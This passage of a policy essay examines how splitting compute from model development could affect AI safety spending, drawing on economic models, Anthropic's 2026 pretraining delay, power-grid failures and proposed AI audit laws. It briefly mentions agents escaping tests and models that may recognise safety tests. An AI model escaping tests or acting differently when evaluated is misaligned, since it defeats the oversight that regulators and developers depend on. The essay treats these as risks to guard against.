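Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a safer practice, people choose to work there because of it, and rivals copy the practice to attract staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this effect, because teams in it gain nothing from a good reputation. Amodei has an interest in the theory, since it helps justify his company's existence, but he accepts that commercial pressure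 to cut corners is "very real". He also admits that a company leading by example speeds up the whole field.

### When dearer compute makes developers safer

A split could raise or lower the price of compute. Google's model team now uses machines that Google runs, and a separate cloud company would add a profit margin. Independent developers might lose discounts from cloud companies that own shares in them. But a provider with no models of its own to protect would have less reason to overcharge developers, and more competition between providers could reduce prices.

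It may seem obvious that cheaper compute would help safety, because testing and safety training both use a lot of it. But developers also use compute to make models more capable, and capable models can be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out which effect should win. Each developer in their model divides its compute between performance and safety:

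p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, while θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes them safer if and only if:

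θ > α / β

If a developer multiplies both its performance compute and its safety compute by c, then s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose the price of compute doubles and the developer halves both, so c is 0.5. Suppose also that α and β are both 0.5 and that the risk of disaster starts at 10%.

| How much harder safety gets as performance rises | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | Risk of disaster after the price rise |
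|---|---|---|
| Slightly (θ = 0.5) | × 0.84 | 11.7% |
| In exact proportion (θ = 1) | No change | 10% |
| Steeply (θ = 2) | × 1.41 | 7.3% |

When θ is 2, the developer uses half as much compute for safety and still becomes safer, because the weaker model is much easier to control. It spends the same amount of money on safety compute in all three cases, since it buys half as much at twice the price. A government that tracked only that spending would see no change, whether the risk had gone up or down. In the full model, developers also adjust how they divide their compute in response to each other, but the threshold for θ stays the same.

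Nobody has a good estimate of θ for today's models. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models get larger, which might favour cheap compute. That evidence dates from 2022 and concerned chatbots that answered questions, which pose a different problem from agents that can escape a test. The Hugging Face incident is at least a warning that safety can get harder as capability grows.

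### Losing a backer

A split might also raise the price of compute for one developer but not for others. Jensen and colleagues examined the reverse case, in which one developer gets a discount. They give Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI as an example of a cloud company offering such a discount.

A small discount can make everyone less safe, because the favoured developer improves its model and its rivals neglect safety to keep up. A very large discount can make everyone safer, because if rivals have no hope of catching up, the favoured developer can stop racing and spend its cheap compute on safety. In the theoretical model, a big enough subsidy can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as one likes. This is an argument for letting a single company get far ahead, which would alarm someone worried about concentrated power. It assumes that the leader wants to win only because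 rivals exist, and gets no extra benefit from a more capable model.

The effect of the discount depends on which developer gets it. If one developer believes that safety is much more expensive than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to help the more cautious developer. If the two differ only slightly, helping the more cautious one can backfire. If one is cautious because it has more to lose from a disaster, it is often better to help its less cautious rival. The cautious developer won't cut its precautions much even when it falls behind, while the rival may take more care once it has a lead.

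On this reasoning, ending Amazon's and Google's support for Anthropic would be most dangerous if Anthropic were far more careful than its competitors. If it were only a little more careful, losing that support might even help. These results come from computer calculations over many sets of assumptions, mostly with two developers, not from mathematical proofs. The model also fixes the number of developers, so it doesn't cover a split that bankrupts one company or brings in new ones.

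Cash from a backer also differs from cheap compute because a developer can spend it on security staff or outside testers, or use it to survive a delay. The largest developers can now raise cash elsewhere. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the largest public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would cover the rent on Colossus 1 for more than five years. A rule that barred suppliers from investing in developers would be much harder on a new developer that had no products and could not yet sell shares to the public.

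### Safety that customers pay for

Developers can also earn money from safety if customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models this as a market in which one company supplies an AI model and several competing companies build products on it. The paper covers the model and application layers, so its results do not directly describe a split between compute and models.

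Tsoy assumes that the application companies, not the model provider, are liable for accidents and suffer the damage to their reputation. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency is liable. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates fees with the application companies. Those companies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

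Even without liability, the provider has some reason to invest in safety, because customers will pay more for a safer model that saves them money. But the provider gets only part of the saving. Suppose $6 million of safety work would save ten customers $1 million each, and the provider could capture half the savings through higher fees. It would collect an extra $5 million and lose $1 million overall, even though the total savings of $10 million exceed the cost of the work. The customers would all be better off if they could agree to pay for it together, but each negotiates separately.

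Competition among the application companies can lead them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. But competition also reduces their profits, which can give them less reason to invest. When the provider invests more in safety, the application companies invest less, although the total does not fall. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never reduces the total either, unless it is so strict that companies stop offering or using the model.

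In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable and finds similar results. But the model leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy considers errors that become steadily rarer as companies collect more safety data, and assumes that someone in the chain pays for each accident. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but it has no comparable reason to pay for one that is less useful to a terrorist.

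A compute provider could face a similar problem with security. If better protection against theft would benefit six developers, the provider might recover only part of that value in rent. An integrated company keeps the full benefit to its own model, so a split could weaken the incentive to invest. But a neutral provider with more customers could also spread the cost more widely, which would strengthen the incentive. Tsoy's model doesn't show which effect would be larger, but it does suggest that contracts alone may leave security underfunded.

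### What developers spend

These theories are hard to check because there is little public information on what developers spend on safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them. That phrase is too imprecise to compare companies, since another company could truthfully use it while devoting half as large a share.

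Even an exact figure for safety spending would depend on what the company counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Security for model weights protects the public from thieves and also protects trade secrets. To compare spending before and after a split, regulators would need AI companies to file accounts in a standard form, as utilities do. Those accounts would have to include staff, computing power and delay as well as money.

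In November 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of spending on safety through staff and delay. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

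Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the previous months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

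The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. The group wants a far longer pause but calls Anthropic's changes a step in the right direction.

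Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

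These forecasts estimate how long dangerous capabilities will take to arrive, but a delay also gives the security team time to work on its defences. For at least six weeks, there will be no new weights to steal. If the team closes a serious gap in that time, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would have.

The episode also shows that a developer can slow down without owning its data centres. Six weeks' rent on Colossus 1 is about $1.7 billion, but Anthropic can use rented machines for its existing products and smaller experiments while the large run is on hold. It also had the money from its stock market listing. A new developer with no products to run and no cloud company willing to invest in it would find the same six weeks much harder to afford.

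## Who pays to prevent rare disasters in separated industries

Anthropic chose to delay its next model and is paying for that decision. If the delay prevents a disaster, most of the benefit will go to people who don't own its shares or use its products. Electricity companies face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on protection against storms and cascading blackouts. After two large failures in North America, governments stopped relying on companies to make that decision alone.

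### Protection that pays for everyone except the company

Suppose a company can spend $2 million a year on protection that removes a 5% yearly chance of a $200 million loss. The company would bear only $20 million of the loss, in repairs and missed sales, and other people would bear the rest. A company that cares only about profit buys protection when:

p × F > c

Here p is the yearly chance of the failure, F is the part of the loss that falls on the company, and c is the yearly cost of protection. The company does not pay for protection because p × F is $1 million and c is $2 million. For society as a whole, the protection is worth 5% of $200 million, or $10 million a year. The company would pay only if it bore more than $40 million of the loss.

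Splitting a company can make this worse. Suppose an integrated electricity company would bear $50 million of the loss, $20 million at its power plants and $30 million in its wires and retail businesses. Protecting the plants is worth $2.5 million a year to the company, so it will spend the $2 million needed. After a split, the protection is worth $1 million to the owner of the plants and $1.5 million to the owner of the wires and retail businesses, so neither will spend $2 million alone. They could share the cost by contract, but the second company would have to check that the first had done the work. If twenty companies benefited, each would prefer the others to pay.

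Alphabet is in a similar position. If Gemini caused a disaster, customers might also leave Google Cloud and Google Search, so Alphabet has a reason to prevent it that a separate Gemini company would not have. But neither company would bear most of the harm to strangers, which is likely to be the largest part of the damage from an AI disaster.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

A government could make the company liable for the whole $200 million. Protection would then be worth $10 million a year to the company, and it would pay for it. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out. If the company has only $30 million, a $200 million judgment costs it $30 million. Protection is then worth 5% of that, or $1.5 million a year, and the company again does not pay for it.

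Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if the risk is too great for society, and then spend too little on making it safe.

The assets a company needs before protection is worth buying depend partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose protection costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 6% to 1%. Under strict liability, protection reduces the company's expected payments by 5% of its assets, so the company needs more than $40 million in assets to justify the cost. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so protection removes the whole 6% chance of having to pay, and a little over $33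 million is enough. However, a negligence rule requires a court to decide what a careful company would have done, which is easier for a frozen pipe than for an AI model.

Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If the company with $30 million bought $200 million of cover, 85% of its premium would pay for losses it could never have paid itself, so it has little reason to buy the cover. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and charge careless companies more. If insurers can't see those precautions, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance can make a company less careful, because its own assets are no longer at risk.

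Governments can also extend liability to a richer party, such as a parent company. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the richer party can control what the other does. A compute provider might have the money to pay for a developer's mistakes, but it knows little about the developer's safety tests. If it were liable, it might turn away new developers.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the blackout was preventable and began with FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

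Shortly after 3 p.m., the grid was still within its limits and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. FirstEnergy's operators didn't understand what was happening because their alarm software had stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and nobody in the control room realised it until 3:42. The regional grid operator, MISO, could not see the problem clearly either. One of its engineers had switched off a monitoring program's automatic updates to correct an error, and forgot to switch them back on before he went to lunch.

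FirstEnergy could have contained the blackout within northern Ohio by cutting off some of its own customers in time. NERC, the industry's reliability body, later told the company to be able to cut demand around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, more than 40 times as much, and most of the people affected were other companies' customers. FirstEnergy therefore had much less reason than the region as a whole to trim its trees, test its alarms or disconnect Cleveland.

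NERC had reliability standards at the time, but compliance was voluntary, and nobody had to fix the faults that audits found. Its members voted on the standards, and their dues paid for its $13 million budget. NERC had no requirements for managing trees near power lines, and some of its standards were so vague that FirstEnergy could treat inadequate practices as compliant.

The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Regulated companies would not spend money on reliability unless regulators let them recover it from customers, and unregulated companies would not spend it unless they expected a profit. So the task force also wanted regulators to confirm that companies could recover sensible spending through transmission charges. It proposed funding NERC through a surcharge on transmission bills, so that NERC would no longer depend on the companies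 it oversaw.

Congress made the standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005 (Hydro-Québec, *Reliability News No. 4*). FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) set out how an organisation could qualify to write and enforce them. NERC was the only obvious candidate, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*, and FERC chose it in July 2006. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, and FERC says a penalty must reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to correct it.

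A fine for missing protection can work where liability for a disaster fails, because inspectors can impose it before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, the company would lose $1 million a year by paying for protection, so an expected fine of slightly more than that each year would change its decision. If inspectors caught the missing protection in half of all years, a fine of slightly more than $2 million would be enough, and even the company with only $30 million could pay it.

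### The 2021 Texas freeze

In February 2021, severe cold shut down power plants across Texas and the south central United States. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

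For more than two days, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was short an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. To prevent a total collapse, it ordered power cuts to customers that reached 20,000 megawatts. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed very low for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, about 17,000 more megawatts of generation would have started disconnecting.

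Across the region, freezing equipment caused 44% of the failures and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused 31%. Power plants in the northern United States usually have their boilers and turbines inside buildings. Southern plants often leave theirs outdoors to keep them from overheating in summer, so they need insulation, wind breaks and electric cables that warm the pipes. About four-fifths of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures the owners had said their plants could withstand.

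Gas wells froze too, and production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Many power plants had bought gas or pipeline space on cheaper contracts that did not guarantee delivery. Grid operators made the shortage worse when they cut power to some gas facilities. A facility could ask its utility to put it on a protected list, but if it had not asked, the grid operator might not know that power plants depended on it.

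After a freeze in February 2011, federal investigators recommended most of the necessary precautions. They told power plant owners to inspect heating cables and insulation, build wind breaks, train staff for winter, and find out how cold a plant could get before it failed. They also asked utilities to identify important gas facilities. Owners could ignore this advice, and ten years later 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan.

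In August 2021, FERC approved a mandatory standard requiring plants to have winter plans, but it did not take effect until April 2023. FERC and NERC recommended further rules requiring owners to protect vital equipment and modify existing plants to run at a specified temperature. They also wanted owners to have a chance to recover the cost of those modifications. Texas passed its own winter requirements for power plants and some gas facilities, and Power Magazine describes a growing set of federal and state mandates since the freeze.

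It is too early to say how well the mandatory standards work. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that plant failures in the winter of 2024–25 were in line with earlier years. MRO's *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather* reports 71,022 megawatts of generation lost in the January 2025 storms. A September 2026 review by FERC and NERC found outages of similar size in two storms the following winter. NERC's chief executive said the standards had helped the grid perform well, but that the storms had still brought it "close to the edge."

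### Prices, separation and weak rules

Texas already gave power plant owners a large financial reason to prepare for cold. ERCOT has no capacity market, which would pay plants for being available, so owners depend on high prices during shortages. In the 2021 freeze, the wholesale price reached its legal limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt plant that ran for 70 hours at that price would have earned $315 million. If such a freeze came once in 20 years, that would average almost $16 million a year, far more than the $2 million that protection costs in the earlier example. An owner that had sold its power in advance had a similar incentive, because if its plant froze, it would have to buy replacement power at the emergency price.

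This is a serious objection to the idea that separated companies always underinvest. If prices rise high enough, a plant owner can gain a great deal from protection that also helps the public. The plants still froze, perhaps because owners underestimated the chance of a severe freeze or doubted that the state would let them keep such profits. The reward also shrinks as other owners prepare, because shortages and the high prices they cause become less likely. A plant that protected all its own equipment could still earn nothing if its gas supplier had not prepared.

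Some people blamed restructuring for the 2003 blackout, telling the task force that companies were sending more power over longer distances than the grid's designers had expected. The task force replied that if companies had followed the existing reliability rules, the blackout would not have happened or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. It also noted that several of the causes were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts, going back to 1965, when integrated companies dominated the industry. It still asked for an independent study of competition and reliability.

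FirstEnergy is not a clear example of what happens after separation either. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that the company owned both the first plant to fail that afternoon and the power lines that failed later. Owning both did not make it look after its lines, although Ohio had by then opened its retail market to competition.

The 2021 freeze allows a better comparison because it also hit two neighbouring regions, SPP and MISO South, where most utilities were still integrated. SPP's grid runs from northern Texas to North Dakota, and MISO South covers parts of states such as Louisiana and Arkansas. The table uses figures from FERC and NERC.

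| Region | Usual ownership | Average capacity unavailable | As a share of capacity other than wind and solar | Generating units without winter plans | Largest cut to customers because of power shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Separate | 34,000 MW | 40% | 7% | 20,000 MW |
| SPP | Integrated | 20,000 MW | 30% | 15% | 2,718 MW |
| MISO South | Integrated | 14,500 MW | 35% | 4% | 700 MW |

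The shares are approximate, because some of the unavailable capacity was wind power or plants already closed for maintenance, and the averages cover different days. The weather also differed. Still, the integrated regions lost a large part of their generation, and SPP had the highest share of units without winter plans. Their customers suffered much less than ERCOT's, mainly because SPP and MISO could import power from the east, where it was milder. MISO's imports peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts, while ERCOT's few links to other grids could carry only about 1,200.

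Integrated utilities failed again in December 2022, when the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy ordered rolling blackouts during Winter Storm Elliott. Gas plants accounted for 63% of the unplanned generation losses in that storm, according to congressional testimony by Goggin (2026).

Weak rules therefore explain more of these failures than separation does. Separation could have contributed in Texas, because competing owners could not add the cost of winter protection to regulated bills. The federal inquiry did not examine the market's design, so it does not rule this out. But integrated utilities would have needed mandatory winter standards too.

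### Safety duties for AI developers

Requiring only power plants to protect against cold would not have prevented the Texas blackouts, because the gas wells also needed protection. NERC's standards do not cover gas production, so the 2021 inquiry asked Congress and the states to regulate it. For AI, the duty would fall mainly on the developer, and the compute provider would have a smaller duty to protect the machines that hold the model.

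The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. A developer that rents its machines therefore has to make sure, by contract, that the owner protects them. If Alphabet sold Google Cloud, the duty to protect Gemini's infrastructure would stay with the company that made Gemini.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires incident reports. It leaves much of the framework's content to the developer and does not require an outside audit.

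In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law that would go further. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework within a year of the law's passage and hire an independent auditor to examine the company at least twice a year. The auditor could see unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems, and would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer was following it.

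Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could ask for extra audits. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from about $15 million. It would also protect employees who report violations, with double back pay for those who suffer retaliation. The framework and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

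Trahan explained the choice to regulate developers in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She wants federal rules to focus on "the layer where catastrophic risks originate" and to leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI. She also said the audits are "not a self-certification regime."

But each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor that found too many problems could lose a client. This conflict of interest is much like the one NERC had when it depended on dues from the companies it oversaw. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, CAISI would check that auditors had no ties to the companies they examined, and state attorneys general could ask for the auditors' reports. Having CAISI pay the auditors from a fee on all large developers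 would address the conflict more directly. The industry would still bear the cost, as electricity customers would have under the surcharge proposed for NERC.

Under the revenue threshold, developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million would have to report serious incidents but not undergo an audit. Trahan wants to spare small companies a burden they can't afford. By Shavell's reasoning, though, a company with few assets has the least to fear from liability, so it may need an audit most. If neutral compute providers made it easier for new developers to start, more companies might fall below the threshold. A threshold based partly on what a model can do would also cover small developers with dangerous models.

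The draft has little chance of becoming law as written. Civil society groups and labour unions opposed its three-year block on state laws on AI development. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed several of its other provisions.

The federal government already has a less formal way to examine models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, as ArentFox Schiff notes. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6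 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

This arrangement lets the government act before a disaster, which liability does not. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A power plant's owner can read the winter standard before deciding what to buy, but a developer that doesn't know what the government will object to can't plan its safety spending the same way. The public also can't tell whether the reviews make models safer.

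### Writing a standard when part of the remedy is unknown

Engineers know how to keep a power plant running in the cold. They can use weather records to choose a temperature to design for, calculate how much insulation and heating the pipes need, and inspect the work before winter. If a plant freezes anyway, they can usually find and fix the part that failed. Even so, winter plans did not become mandatory until twelve years after the 2011 freeze.

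Some AI precautions are equally concrete. A standard could require a developer to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests and to limit which employees may copy a model's weights. An auditor could inspect these safeguards much as an engineer inspects heating cables.

The remedy is also incomplete because no known training method reliably stops a highly capable model from doing something dangerous in a situation its developer did not foresee. Running a power plant for three days at the required temperature shows that it meets the standard, but a model that passes a thousand safety tests may still fail in a different situation, or may have recognised the tests. A detailed rule could force every developer to use a method that soon proves inadequate.

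Current laws deal with this partly by letting developers write their own frameworks. This lets them adopt better methods quickly, but it risks repeating the problem with NERC's old standards, which FirstEnergy could interpret to suit itself. The federal draft would address this by having an auditor judge whether each framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about what is acceptable, and a developer might pick the more lenient one.

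Liability could fill some of the gap, because it gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Shavell suggests combining policies, since each has weaknesses. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. The $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market listing is about the same as the lowest estimate of Texas's losses in the 2021 freeze. An AI disaster could cost much more, and a new developer would have far less money.

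Even the winter standards have to allow for problems that have no practical solution. Owners can declare that a plant cannot meet part of the standard, and NERC found that most who did so owned wind or solar farms and said no commercially viable remedy existed. The likely reasons were ice on turbine blades and snow on panels. The exemption is tolerable because a grid operator can plan for those farms to produce little in a storm and rely on other plants. But if an AI developer has no reliable way to prevent a catastrophic failure, another company's safer model does not protect the public from it. A standard would then have to require the developer to delay or restrict the model until the developer could show that the risk was acceptable, and the developer would have to bear the cost of waiting.
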